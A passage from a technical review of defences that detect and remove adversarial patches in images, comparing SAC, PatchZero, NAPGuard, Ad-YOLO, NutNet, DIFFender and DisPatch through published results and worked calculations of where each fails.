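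Wang and colleagues tested APEX against three adaptive attacks, which were designed with knowledge of how it works. APEX restored average precision to slightly below the level it reached against an ordinary patch, which they describe as partial robustness. The attacks took longer to train and did not target every stage of the defence equally. Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences, though defences that rely on universal properties of patches remain relatively effective.

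## Networks trained to find patches

PAD and APEX find patches with hand-written rules, such as a cutoff on mutual information. A defender can instead train a second network to recognise patches from examples. This leaves the detector unchanged, but the defence may miss patches that look unlike its training examples.

### Segment and Complete: training the segmenter

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) introduced SAC, a defence used for comparison in earlier sections. A segmentation network gives every pixel a probability of belonging to a patch, and a completion rule fills in any parts of the patch the network missed. SAC then blacks out the masked pixels and passes the image to the detector.

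Training has two stages. In the first, Liu and colleagues attacked a Faster R-CNN detector on 55,000 images with patches of 100 by 100 pixels. They trained the segmenter, a U-Net (a network that outputs a map as large as its input), to reproduce the outlines of those patches. During training they replaced about 30% of the attacked images with the clean originals, so that the network learned not to mask clean images. The mask includes each pixel whose predicted probability of belonging to a patch exceeds 0.5.

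The second stage, self-adversarial training, prepares the segmenter for attackers who know about it. The trainer pastes a patch at a random location and adjusts its pixels over 200 steps to make the segmenter's mask as wrong as possible. The trainer then updates the segmenter to reduce

λ × (error on clean image) + (1 − λ) × (error on attacked image)

with λ = 0.3. Nobody has to label anything, because the trainer knows where the patch is. The detector plays no part in this stage, so the finished segmenter isn't tied to one detector. When Liu and colleagues put it in front of a different one, SSD, mAP was 38.8% against 100-pixel patches, compared with 44.4% on clean images.

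### The completion rule and its guarantee

Even a well-trained segmenter may miss part of a patch. If the defender knows that the patch is an upright square with sides of s pixels, the completion rule can make up for this. Let M̂ be the segmenter's mask and Q any such square in the image. The Hamming distance d(M̂, Q) is the number of pixels that belong to one but not the other. SAC masks every pixel of every square Q for which

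d(M̂, Q) / s² ≤ γ

where γ is the tolerated error as a share of the square's area.

The guarantee holds because the real patch is one of the candidate squares. If the segmenter's mask differs from it by no more than γs² pixels, the patch passes the test and the rule masks all of it. A smaller mask would not guarantee this, because any square that passes could be the real patch.

Suppose a patch is 50 by 50 pixels and the segmenter misses the top four rows. The mask then differs from the patch by 200 pixels, or 8% of 2,500. With γ = 0.1, the real patch passes. So do the squares one to four rows lower, because each also contains everything the segmenter found. The final mask is 54 rows high and covers the whole patch and four rows of background below it.

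In practice the defender knows neither s nor the right γ. Liu and colleagues therefore tried several sizes (25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 pixels for COCO, and the first four for xView, a set of overhead images) and combined the results. They started with γ = 0.1 and raised it in steps (0.37, 0.56, 0.69 and so on up to 0.99) until at least one square passed. This search weakens the guarantee, which covers only errors up to the value of γ where the search stops. If a wrong square passes at 0.1, the search stops before reaching a real patch that would have passed at 0.37.

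### Round, tilted, large and multiple patches

The table applies the published rule, with the COCO sizes, to patches that the segmenter has found perfectly. These are calculations, not test results.

| Patch | Smallest mismatch with an assumed square | What completion masks |
|---|---|---|
| Upright square, 50 px | 0 | The patch and a margin of up to 2 px |
| Circle, 50 px across | 0.21 | The patch and about as much background again |
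| Square, 50 px, tilted 45° | 0.34 | All but the four tips, about 6% of the patch |
| Upright square, 200 px | 1.56 | Nothing |
| Two separate upright squares, 50 px each | 1.00 | Nothing |

The last two rows are total failures, even though the segmenter made no mistakes. A perfect mask of a 200-pixel patch extends far beyond the largest assumed square, and all the extra pixels count as mismatches. The limit is about 176 pixels, which the 28 cm patch in the corridor example exceeds at distances under 1.6 m. With two patches, the pixels of one count as errors when the rule tests a square around the other. If completion returns nothing, SAC treats the image as clean.

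For patches of unknown shape, Liu and colleagues mask every pixel that either the segmenter or the completion rule marks. This fixes all the failures in the table, but only because the example assumes a perfect segmenter. If the segmenter misses the tips of a tilted patch or a strip of a very large one, the rule is not guaranteed to restore them. SAC therefore relies mostly on the segmenter to handle variation in the shape, orientation and number of patches.

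When Zheng and colleagues raised the number of patches from one to three, SAC's AP with YOLOv3 fell only from 61.9% to 57.3%. The undefended detector's AP fell slightly more, so their version of SAC probably kept the segmenter's own mask.

Liu and colleagues report that SAC, trained only on square patches, remained robust to circles, rectangles, diamonds, triangles and ellipses. A diamond is a tilted square, so this is some evidence of robustness to changes in orientation. However, each shape had about as many pixels as one of the squares from 50 to 125 pixels wide, and no square patch was larger than the largest assumed size.

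### How much each part of SAC contributes

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the defence separately against an attacker who knew how it worked and optimised the patch against the whole pipeline. The figures are mAP with 100-pixel patches.

| Defence | COCO | xView |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 5.3% |
| Segmenter, first stage only | 18.7% | 11.1% |
| With self-adversarial training | 40.5% | 15.4% |
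| With completion (full SAC) | 44.0% | 22.1% |

Self-adversarial training accounts for most of the gain on COCO, while on xView completion contributes about as much as any other component. SAC did not change clean mAP, which was 49.0% on COCO and 27.2% on xView. In the same tests under attack, LGS, the gradient-smoothing defence described earlier, reached only 15.9% on COCO and 5.4% on xView.

SAC was less robust in a later benchmark, where Zheng and colleagues repeated the adaptive attack from the SAC paper on their own set of detectors and found that it bypassed SAC easily. Liu and colleagues had optimised a new patch for each image, whereas Zheng and colleagues used universal patches, each meant to hide people in many images.

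Printed patches needed a separate segmenter. Liu and colleagues drew accurate outlines around the patches in APRICOT, the set of photographed patches that PAD also used, and trained a larger U-Net on 742 of the photographs. They tested it on 138 APRICOT photographs of six other patches. The attack success rate fell from 7.97% (11 photographs) to 2.17% (3 photographs). The segmenter evidently recognised some patches it had not seen, but a difference of eight photographs is too small to establish how reliably it does so.

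### PatchZero: the same idea for several tasks

*PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) presented a similar defence at about the same time. Its segmenter is a PSPNet, a standard segmentation network, initialised with weights pretrained on ImageNet. PatchZero widens the resulting mask by a few pixels to catch missed edges, then fills the masked area with the dataset's average pixel value. It has no completion rule, so it doesn't assume that a patch is square or that there is only one. The training patches varied in size as well as position.

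Xu and colleagues train only the segmenter, again in two stages. They first use patches aimed at the downstream model, the classifier or detector that receives the repaired image. Once the segmenter begins to find these patches, they switch to ones that attack both networks together, generating new ones at every training step. Starting with the joint attack would not work well, because an untrained segmenter gives the attacker's optimisation nearly random directions.

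The joint attack also has to handle the step that turns probabilities into a yes-or-no mask. A small change to a pixel usually leaves the mask unchanged, so the attacker can't tell how to improve the patch. Xu and colleagues calculate the attack's improvements as if the step were a smooth curve, which makes the attack a harder and more informative test of their defence.

On ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the image, the undefended classifier's accuracy was 81.6% on clean images and 14.4% under attack. PatchZero raised accuracy under attack to 75.6% when the attacker ignored the defence and to 55.5% when the attacker targeted it. PatchCleanser, which needs the patch size in advance, reached 64.3% when the attacker ignored the defence. Xu and colleagues did not test PatchCleanser against an attacker who targeted it, but its certificates hold whatever the attacker knows, so PatchZero's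 higher accuracy against an attacker who ignores the defence doesn't make it the safer choice.

PatchZero did better on overhead images from RESISC-45, although the patches there covered 9% of the image. Accuracy was 92.9% on clean images, 3.0% under attack without a defence, and 81.2% with PatchZero against the joint attack. Patches may be easier for the network to distinguish from fields and rooftops than from the varied contents of ImageNet.

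Xu and colleagues also applied PatchZero to UCF101, a collection of short clips of human actions, and report better results than earlier defences for video. The video classifier stays unchanged and receives frames with the patch already removed. PSPNet works on single images, so finding a patch in one frame doesn't help it find the same patch in the next, where it may be smaller or at a different angle.

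### NAPGuard: a detector for naturalistic patches

*NAPGuard* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) finds patches with an object detector that has a single class, "patch", and runs separately from the detector it protects. It targets naturalistic patches. Wu and colleagues reason that the adversarial part of a patch lies mainly in its fine detail, and that naturalistic patches are hard to find because their fine detail resembles that of their surroundings.

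They therefore train the network on each image twice, once as it is and once after sharpening:

G(x) = x − ∇²x

Here ∇²x is the Laplacian, which APEX also uses, and subtracting it exaggerates edges. In a single row of pixels, the values 10, 10, 10, 20, 20, 20 become 10, 10, 0, 30, 20, 20. This strengthens fine detail throughout the picture, which makes the scene more like the patch. Training then minimises

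(1 − α)L_d + αL_a + βL_p

L_d and L_a are the detection errors on the original and sharpened images. L_p is the difference between the network's internal features for the two images, and α and β are weights. L_p pushes the network towards features that persist when the patch and scene have similar detail.

At inference, NAPGuard blurs part of the image before searching for patches, to suppress natural features that could interfere with detection. It removes fine detail with a low-pass filter and selects the pixels whose filtered value exceeds the mean by a set number of standard deviations. It then blurs those pixels in the original image. As printed, this test selects bright areas, so it would blur a white dog but not a black one, although both are equally natural.

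Wu and colleagues also built the GAP dataset, with 9,266 images and 25 patches, 15 of them naturalistic. They report that NAPGuard beat earlier methods at detecting naturalistic patches by an average of 60 percentage points of AP. This result doesn't measure how well the protected detector recovers afterwards.

Other groups found that NAPGuard's performance depends heavily on the test images. *SpaNN* reports that it drops clearly from GAP's second difficulty level to its third. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), NAPGuard found patches with an AP of 99.5% on INRIA but 43% to 58% on four other datasets, where it often drew boxes too small or missed the patch.

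NAPGuard outputs upright boxes, which fit tilted or irregular patches poorly. Zheng and colleagues attribute its weaker results on irregular outlines to these boxes and to training only on rectangular patches, but their results give this explanation limited support. With NAPGuard, AP was 78.5% against a square patch, between 74.1% and 77.4% against round, dog-shaped and cartoon patches, and only 52.2% against a rectangular patch called AdvCloak. The attacks also differ in strength and appearance, which probably affect these results more than shape does.

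### Ad-YOLO: retraining the detector instead

*Adversarial YOLO* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2021) adds "patch" to the classes that the YOLOv2 detector can recognise. For each candidate box, YOLOv2 outputs four coordinates, a confidence score and one score for each of the 20 VOC classes. Ad-YOLO also outputs a score for the patch class. This adds almost no running time, but the detector needs retraining, which took four days on four graphics processors.

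Ad-YOLO adds a class for patches and learns to report a person and the patch on that person's chest as two overlapping objects, so it doesn't need to remove the patch or reconstruct what it hides. Accuracy on clean images fell slightly, from 73.05% to 72.35% mAP on VOC and from 88.1% to 86.9% AP for people on INRIA. When Ji and colleagues trained a new patch against each detector, AP was 33.9% for YOLOv2 and 80.3% for Ad-YOLO. Ordinary adversarial training, without the patch class, reached at most 61.7%.

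The evidence that Ad-YOLO can handle new patches is weaker. AP was 78.7% with patches from the training set and 77.8% with held-out ones, both on photographs not used in training. But all 200 patches came from one attack method. Ji and colleagues ran it 20 times and saved ten versions of the patch from each run, so a held-out patch may be an earlier or later version of one in the training set.

Later results for Ad-YOLO need careful interpretation because Zheng and colleagues did not use it as designed. They turned its patch boxes into masks, filled them in and passed the image to another detector, as they did for the other defences. Used this way, Ad-YOLO failed against an appearing attack because it labelled the patch as a person and so left it in the picture.

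### Patches unlike the training examples

In the tests by Jing and colleagues described in the previous section, SAC found every DPATCH patch but almost none of two naturalistic types. Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured the overlap (IoU) between masks and patches, pooled over all images. SAC's IoU was 21.2% for T-SEA, a conventional patch, but 0.07% for GNAP and 1.32% for DM-NAP, both of which show dogs. On those two, SAC changed the detectors' AP by less than 0.2 points.

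Naturalistic patches are also weaker attacks, which limits the harm when a defence misses them. Without a defence, average AP was 73.5% under GNAP and 71.2% under DM-NAP, compared with 36.6% under T-SEA.

Zheng and colleagues dispute NAPGuard's explanation of why naturalistic patches are hard to find. They found little difference in the amount of fine detail between naturalistic and conventional patches. They also compared the patches using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features a pretrained network extracts from them. Conventional patches from different attacks were close together, while naturalistic ones were spread out. Training a network on a few conventional attacks therefore prepares it for most other conventional attacks, but not for naturalistic ones. The patches that an attack called TC-EGA produced against YOLOv2 support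 this account. They are not naturalistic, but they are also far from the rest, and they evade both NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether more varied training data would help by retraining three defences on their APDE dataset, which contains 94 patches from 13 attack methods. They left out the AdvCloak and AdvTshirt attacks, so the last two rows of the table show how the defences perform against attacks absent from the new training data. Each cell gives AP for people before and after retraining.

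| Attack | SAC | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 51.8% → 71.6% | 66.6% → 72.5% | 83.6% → 86.3% |
| TC-EGA | 58.2% → 71.4% | 63.5% → 70.9% | 68.5% → 85.3% |
| AdvPatch | 56.5% → 73.3% | 65.5% → 72.1% | 78.5% → 85.1% |
| GNAP | 70.0% → 76.9% | 72.9% → 78.5% | 79.0% → 85.4% |
| DM-NAP | 68.5% → 76.5% | 69.3% → 76.8% | 71.4% → 85.7% |
| AdvCloak (held out) | 4.2% → 71.3% | 18.3% → 22.4% | 52.2% → 73.2% |
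| AdvTshirt (held out) | 34.3% → 64.5% | 8.2% → 37.5% | 50.2% → 70.9% |

Retraining helped in all 21 cases. Zheng and colleagues' headline result is an average gain of 15.09 points, but the gains varied widely. SAC's gain of 67 points on AdvCloak makes up more than a fifth of the total. The gains averaged 9.6 points on attacks in the training set and 28.7 on held-out attacks, mainly because the original defences did so badly on the held-out ones.

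SAC and NAPGuard partly generalised to the held-out attacks, though both did worse on them than on the familiar ones. Ad-YOLO hardly improved on AdvCloak. The held-out patches differed from the training patches only in appearance, since Zheng and colleagues pasted both onto people from the same two photo collections in the same way.

Other training sets gave mixed results. Retraining SAC on GAP raised its AP against AdvCloak to 63.2%, so a dataset with 25 patches provided most of the improvement. Against AdvTshirt, its AP reached only 45.1%, compared with 64.5% after training on APDE. Retraining NAPGuard on APRICOT lowered its AP from 52.2% to 43.9% against AdvCloak and from 50.2% to 41.3% against AdvTshirt. APRICOT has 60 patches, more than twice as many as GAP, so the number of patches alone doesn't determine how well a defence generalises. APRICOT is also much smaller and shows printed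 patches in real scenes, while the test patches were digital.

### Training on one patch and testing on nine others

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, isolated the effect of appearance with a simpler task. Their system only decides whether an image contains a patch, not where it is, so it could trigger an alarm but couldn't supply a mask. A pretrained network extracts features from each image, and a conventional classifier uses them to label the image "clean" or "patched".

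The study used ten patches optimised against the same three image classifiers. When the training and test images contained the same patch, the best combination, VGG16 features with an AdaBoost classifier, was right about 99% of the time. Each combination was then trained on one patch and tested on the other nine, and this was repeated for each of the ten. A vision transformer with a linear classifier had the best average accuracy in this test, 79.9% on COCO images and 76.9% on ImageNet. Guessing would give 50% if clean and patched images were equally common. AdaBoost was among the classifiers that lost the most accuracy, so choosing a defence by its score on familiar patches would have missed the best one for unfamiliar patches.

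With the better combination, average accuracy on COCO also depended on the training patch, ranging from 73% to 86%. Changing the colours and geometry of the training images raised accuracy by only about one point.

Kumar and Agarwal also added three kinds of noise, similar to what a camera sensor produces, to the test images but not the training images. Accuracy on unfamiliar patches fell by another 5 to 6 points. On familiar patches, the linear classifier with VGG16 features lost only 2 to 3 points, so in these tests unfamiliar patches reduced accuracy far more than noise did.

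## Comparing the image with what a generative model expects

The networks in the previous section are trained on example patches, so they do worst on patches unlike those examples. A defence can avoid this problem by using a generative model trained on ordinary images instead. A model trained on enough street scenes can closely reproduce a sleeve or a stretch of pavement, but it does badly on unfamiliar content, which should include most adversarial patches. The defence passes the image through the model, compares the output with the original and treats large differences as signs of a patch.

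The comparison needs no template for the patch's size, outline or position. It does need a model that handles ordinary images well and patches badly, and the second requirement is harder to meet than it sounds.

### NutNet: an autoencoder that must not copy patches

*I Don’t Know You, But I Can Catch You* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents NutNet, a defence built around an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it from the compressed version. NutNet's autoencoder has about 5,000 parameters, compared with over a million in SAC's segmenter and over 25 million in PatchZero's.

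The obvious training method is to show the autoencoder clean images and reward accurate copies. Lin and colleagues argue that this fails because the network learns to copy any input, including patches. They therefore also paste blocks of random noise, scaled and stretched into various patterns, onto the clean images. For these altered images, the autoencoder should output noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Training minimises

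D(x, E(x)) + μ(E(x′)) + D(σ²(E(x′)), 1)

where x is a clean image, x′ is the same image with noise pasted on, E is the autoencoder and D measures distance. The symbols μ and σ² stand for the mean and variance of the output. The first term rewards accurate copies of clean images, and the other two are meant to spoil the copies of altered ones. As printed, the second term would push the mean below zero instead of towards it, so the program presumably uses its square or absolute value.

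Lin and colleagues describe this as training on clean samples only. NutNet's training data includes no adversarial patches, but it does include the noise blocks. The type of noise seems to matter little, since uniform noise worked about as well as Gaussian noise.

At run time, NutNet works in five steps:

1. It cuts the image into blocks that don't overlap. An image of 416 by 416 pixels gives 1,024 blocks of 13 by 13.
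2. The autoencoder rebuilds each block separately.
3. A coarse mask marks every block whose average error exceeds a threshold, κ₁.
4. A fine mask marks every pixel whose own error exceeds a second threshold, κ₂.
5. NutNet fills the pixels that both masks mark with grey.

The fine mask lets NutNet follow a tilted or curved patch outline, and the coarse mask discards stray pixels elsewhere in the image. Against a conventional patch on the YOLOv3 detector, AP fell from 83.7% with both masks to 76.3% with the coarse mask alone and 68.7% with the fine mask alone.

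### What the blocks can and cannot follow

Lin and colleagues chose 13-pixel blocks because the smallest effective patches in earlier attacks were about 1/30 of the image's height. When the corridor frame from earlier sections is shrunk to 416 pixels wide, the 28 cm patch is one block wide at 7 m. Farther away, every block that contains part of the patch also contains background, and the result depends on where the patch falls on the grid.

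At 9 m, the patch is 10 pixels wide. Its error might be 0.3, against 0.02 elsewhere (invented values), with κ₁ at 0.12 to match the setting for the main results. If the patch lies inside one block, that block's average error is 0.19 and NutNet finds it. If the patch is centred on the corner where four blocks meet, each block averages 0.06 and NutNet masks nothing. A shift of a few pixels between video frames could therefore leave the patch unmasked.

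The same averaging limits the shapes NutNet can follow. A strip 3 pixels wide crossing a block raises the block's average to only 0.08, however long the strip is. For the same reason, the tips of a tilted square remain in the image where they barely enter a neighbouring block.

Larger blocks make this worse. The corridor patch fills a 26-pixel block only at distances up to 3.5 m, and a 52-pixel block only up to 1.75 m. On YOLOv3, AP against the conventional patch was 83.7% with 13-pixel blocks, 83.5% with 26-pixel blocks and 73.6% with 52-pixel blocks.

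There is no matching upper limit, because NutNet checks each block separately. When Lin and colleagues enlarged a patch from 0.2 to 0.4 times the diagonal of the person's box, AP with NutNet fell from 76.2% to 34.4%. Plain grey squares of the same sizes gave 79.8% and 33.4%, so NutNet had removed nearly all of the patch's adversarial effect, and the rest of the loss came from covering up the person. The test is weak evidence about performance at a distance, because it changed the patch's size relative to the person, and walking away from the camera does not.

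### NutNet's results

Lin and colleagues tested NutNet on six detectors. It raised average AP under hiding attacks from 49.3% to 72.6%. Under appearing attacks, where AP measures how reliably the detector reports the false object, NutNet cut AP from 80.1% to 2.0%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.4%, and detection took about 8% longer.

On a set of rotated and rescaled patches, NutNet's masks covered 97% of the patch area, compared with 53% for SAC and 39% for Jedi. These figures are IoA measured against the patch, so they don't reflect any masking outside it. NutNet also restored detection best in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, although its masks were only average in accuracy.

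For the physical test, Lin and colleagues printed patches 40 or 50 cm wide and filmed them while the camera and the target moved relative to each other. NutNet cut the share of frames in which a conventional hiding patch worked from 83.0% to 0.7%. For a patch that makes the detector report a person, the share fell from 98.7% to 5.6%. They don't report results separately by distance or angle. On the APRICOT photographs, most failures occurred in poor light, where people also struggle to see the patch.

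The best thresholds depend on the type of attack. Raising them from the lowest pair in the paper to the highest increased YOLOv2's AP under a hiding attack from 64.8% to 79.4%, and its clean AP from 80.0% to 87.7%. But it also increased AP for the false person created by an appearing patch from 0% to 45.7%. Partly covering a hiding patch is enough to stop it working, as masking a random half of its pixels raised AP from 21.8% to 72.2%. An appearing patch evidently needs more thorough removal, so a defender who doesn't know the attacker's goal can't pick thresholds that suit both.

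Patches optimised with knowledge of NutNet did not defeat it. AP stayed at 76.9% or higher on three YOLO detectors, and these patches were also weaker against the same detectors without a defence.

### Diffusion models

NutNet can only delete a patch, because its 5,000-parameter autoencoder is too small to generate a convincing replacement for what the patch covers, such as a person's torso. A diffusion model is an image generator that can do this. During training, the developer adds random noise to ordinary images, from faint grain to complete static, and the network learns to remove it. To create a new picture, the model starts from static and removes a little noise at a time, and each step brings the picture closer to the kind of image it learned from. A text prompt can steer the result, and some versions specialise in inpainting, which means filling in a missing part of an image. The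 model can also rework a whole picture by adding a moderate amount of noise and removing it again.

An earlier defence, DiffPure, uses that last method to remove the faint, image-wide changes of older adversarial examples. It doesn't work on patches because no single noise level removes the patch and keeps the scene. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024) shows this using a noise ratio that runs from 0 (no noise) to 1. The patch survives at ratios of 0.15 and 0.5, and the structure of the whole scene is lost at 0.7 and 0.9.

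### DIFFender: where two denoised versions disagree

*DIFFender* (Kang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses this failure. At a ratio of about 0.5, the model restores the ordinary parts of an image well, but it neither cleans the patch nor reproduces it. When the model denoises the image twice, the results agree over most of the picture but differ on the patch.

DIFFender therefore compares two of the model's outputs, rather than comparing an output with the original image. It adds noise to the image at a ratio of 0.5 and predicts the clean image twice, once with a text prompt and once with empty text. Each prediction uses a single denoising step, so it is blurry but much faster than full denoising. DIFFender averages the difference between the predictions over three repetitions and applies a cutoff to get a mask, which it smooths and widens slightly. If it finds a patch, it inpaints the masked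 area with the same diffusion model, using the full sequence of steps.

Kang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the disagreement. A patch may be more complex than anything in real photographs, or it may be an ordinary picture in a place where it doesn't belong. If the second reason is correct, DIFFender could find naturalistic patches that have no unusual texture.

The prompts can be plain words, such as "adversarial" for finding the patch and "clean" for repairing the image. Kang and colleagues got better results by replacing the words with adjustable vectors and tuning them on eight attacked images. The tuning compares the mask with the true one, and compares the repaired image with the clean original, both pixel by pixel and in a classifier's internal features. With the Inception-V3 classifier, tuning raised accuracy against Brown and colleagues' type of patch from 77.9% with plain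 words to 88.3%.

The table gives accuracy on 512 ImageNet images that Inception-V3 classifies correctly when there is no attack or defence. AdvP is Brown and colleagues' attack, GDPA also optimises the patch's position, and RHDE searches for the best position for a realistic sticker.

| Attack | No defence | Jedi | SAC | DIFFender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 100% | 92.2% | 92.8% | 91.4% |
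| AdvP | 0.0% | 67.6% | 84.2% | 88.3% |
| LaVAN | 8.2% | 20.3% | 65.2% | 71.9% |
| GDPA | 64.8% | 74.6% | 68.0% | 75.0% |
| RHDE | 39.8% | 47.7% | 41.0% | 53.5% |

DIFFender had the best accuracy under every attack, including the AdvP and LaVAN attacks, which took the defence into account. The tuning images contained only AdvP patches, so the other three rows show that the prompts also work against attacks they weren't tuned on. But the realistic stickers still fooled the classifier on nearly half of the images, which is some evidence against relying on the out-of-place explanation.

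Kang and colleagues also put stickers on real objects from ten categories and filmed them from several positions. With the camera straight on, DIFFender raised accuracy from 28.9% to 80.9%. Modest changes of angle lowered this a little, to 77.7% when the view turned 30 degrees sideways and 75.4% when it tilted 15 degrees up or down. Accuracy was 73.8% when the distance changed. All the tests used image classifiers or face recognition, so they don't show whether a detector would find a person in the repaired image.

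### DisPatch: regenerate first, then decide

DisPatch, by Ma and colleagues, uses diffusion to defend object detectors. It regenerates the whole image before looking for a patch. An inpainting model needs part of the image as context, so it can't regenerate everything at once. DisPatch therefore divides the image into a 32 by 32 chessboard. The model regenerates the white squares from the black ones in one pass and the black squares from the white ones in another. Together, the regenerated squares form a complete new image.

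DisPatch does not need the patch's location as input, but its chessboard makes it dependent on the patch's scale. It resizes every image to 512 by 512 pixels, so each square is 16 pixels wide. If the corridor frame is squeezed to that size, a square corresponds to 40 by 22.5 pixels of the original. The patch is narrower than a square at 9 m, but at 1 m it spans about 7 squares by 12, and the model regenerates most of them from neighbouring squares that are also part of the patch. This may explain why Ma and colleagues sometimes saw patch-like patterns in the output, though they report that the patterns no longer affected the detector.

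The size of the squares is a compromise. On a 16 by 16 board, a square can completely hide a small object, which the model may then paint out. A 64 by 64 board leaves too little context between the gaps and produces visible chequered artefacts. For a conventional patch on YOLOv3, mAP was 88.8% with 16 squares per side, 90.3% with 32 and 74.7% with 64.

To decide what to replace, DisPatch measures how much each pixel's colour changed and smooths the result. It then uses k-means clustering to split the pixels into two groups, placing each pixel in the group whose average is closer to its own smoothed value. DisPatch replaces the pixels in the group with the larger changes with those from the new image and keeps the rest of the original.

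This avoids a fixed threshold, but it always produces two groups, so DisPatch alters part of every clean image. Suppose five areas of a clean image changed by 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.09 and 0.10. The split falls between 0.05 and 0.09, and DisPatch replaces the last two areas. If the image also had a patch that changed by 0.60, the patch would form its own group and DisPatch would leave the five ordinary areas as they were. Ma and colleagues accept the changes to clean images because the replacement is a plausible version of the same content rather than a black or grey hole.

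### DisPatch's scores

Ma and colleagues tested hiding attacks on the INRIA photographs with YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and DETR. For appearing attacks, they used 873 APRICOT photographs and three detectors. The table gives recall for people, averaged over several IoU cutoffs. Its last two columns give the share of appearing attacks that made the detector report any false object, and the share that made it report the specific object the attacker wanted.

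| Defence | Clean mAP | Hiding: mAP | Hiding: recall | Appearing, any object: ASR | Appearing, chosen object: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 68.6% | 62.7% | 42.4% | 8.2% |
| SAC | 92.4% | 70.1% | 61.0% | 41.1% | 3.0% |
| Jedi | 94.2% | 83.4% | 63.7% | 33.7% | 3.3% |
| NutNet | 94.3% | 81.2% | 65.8% | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| PAD | 93.9% | 87.2% | 68.1% | 33.8% | 1.7% |
| DisPatch | 95.1% | 89.3% | 66.7% | 24.8% | 1.3% |

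DisPatch has the best mAP and the lowest attack success rates, but some margins are thin. It ties with NutNet on appearing attacks in general, and PAD finds slightly more hidden people. DisPatch's advantage is that it does well against both kinds of attack, while PAD is weaker against appearing attacks and NutNet against hiding ones. PAD's attack success rate is far higher here than in its own paper, partly because detectors sometimes identified its black fill as an object.

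DisPatch slightly raised mAP on clean images. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the diffusion model, which was trained on the same COCO photographs as the detectors and may shift new images towards that style. This suggests that part of DisPatch's score comes from the shared training data, a benefit that a defender with a different camera might not get.

In a test with printed patches about 30 cm wide, an attack counted as successful in a frame unless YOLOv3 detected the person with a score above 0.9. DisPatch cut the attack success rate from 99% to 20% indoors, from 80% to 17% in outdoor light and from 100% to 26% in shadow. With NutNet, the rates were 24%, 23% and 27% in the same conditions. These are far higher than the rates in NutNet's own paper, which is unsurprising given the strict criterion.

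Patches designed to survive regeneration did not defeat DisPatch. Detection stayed at about the same level as against ordinary patches, and these patches were much weaker than ordinary ones against an undefended detector.

DisPatch takes 0.32 seconds per image on an A100, a powerful data-centre graphics card. Ma and colleagues recommend DisPatch for recorded footage and other uses that can tolerate a delay. Increasing the number of denoising steps from the default 5 to 50 took ten times as long and gave almost the same mAP.

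### Drones: treating the patch as something in the way

In *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection*, Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud (2024) needed a defence light enough to run on a drone. They also noticed that much of the damage did not depend on the adversarial pattern. Across seven detectors, an adversarial patch covering a fifth of a vehicle's bounding box hid 84% of the vehicles that the detector had found without the patch, while a plain grey patch of the same size hid 53%.

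One defence treats every patch as an obstruction and trains an autoencoder to restore the vehicle underneath. The network learns from drone photographs with pictures of ordinary textures pasted onto the vehicles, and is trained to output the original photographs. Training uses neither adversarial patches nor the detector that the network will protect. The network outputs the whole cleaned image, so it needs no mask, threshold or separate repair step.

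Altitude changes a vehicle's size in the image, and the training allows for this by scaling each texture to 15% to 35% of the vehicle's box. However, Pathak and colleagues left out vehicles smaller than 0.1% of the image. In their 640 by 640 pixel images, a vehicle at that limit is about 20 by 20 pixels, with a patch about 9 pixels wide, so the results don't cover flights high enough to make vehicles smaller than that. The training also rotates each texture by no more than 20 degrees either way, while a drone circling a car can see a patch on its roof at any angle.

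The defence cut the attack success rate from 84% to 59%, which still leaves more than half of the attacked vehicles hidden, and added about 4% to processing time. The result is much weaker than NutNet's, though the task is harder. The restored areas look translucent and still show traces of the patch. A physical test used 1:50 toy cars photographed from 1 to 6 feet, equivalent to about 15 to 90 m for real cars. The paper presents this test as a proof of concept and gives no success rate for it.

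### What each defence must learn from

All of these defences avoid training a network on a large collection of adversarial patches, but they replace it with different requirements.

| Defence | Ordinary images | Stand-ins for patches | Adversarial patches | Link to the protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Clean photographs | Random noise blocks | None | None |
| DIFFender | Those behind a pretrained diffusion model | None | Eight attacked images, with masks | Tuning uses a classifier's features |
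| DisPatch | The detector's own training images | None | None | Same training data |
| Drone defence | Drone photographs with boxes around vehicles | Pictures of textures | None | None |

The stand-ins reflect assumptions about what patches look like. Pathak and colleagues acknowledge that patterns unlike their training textures are likely to escape their defence. NutNet's noise blocks seem to generalise further, but YOLOv2's AP with NutNet was lower against a naturalistic patch (65% to 71%) than against the conventional ones (72% to 80%). As with APEX, a defender may still need patches to choose NutNet's thresholds.

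### Why harmless objects can disappear

A large reconstruction error shows that the model couldn't reproduce part of the image, and an attack is only one possible reason. A carnival costume, a mural or a newly designed road sign may be just as hard to reproduce as an adversarial patch. NutNet has a further difficulty because each block gives the autoencoder only a fragment of the image. A person can recognise a patterned scarf from its shape and position, but a 13-pixel piece of it may not resemble anything in the training photographs. In examples published by Ma and colleagues, NutNet found every patch but also masked harmless parts of the scene.

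DIFFender has a similar problem with harmless things that are out of place. If it detects a naturalistic patch because a picture of a dog is out of place on someone's chest, it would also flag an ordinary T-shirt with a dog on it.

The consequences depend on how the defence repairs the image. NutNet leaves a grey hole where the object was. DisPatch replaces the object with something more typical, which does less damage to the picture but could turn a rare object into a common one without visible sign. Across the undamaged parts of the INRIA images, the mean squared change was 0.0011 with NutNet, 0.0024 with DisPatch and 0.0066 with PAD, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. These averages are reassuring for pedestrian photographs, but they don't show what happens to a rare object, because it makes up a tiny share of the pixels.

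Training on more varied images should reduce such mistakes, but it could also make the model better at reproducing patches. An autoencoder that copies everything, which Lin and colleagues warn against, would never remove a harmless object, but it would never find a patch either.

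## Filling the region where the patch was

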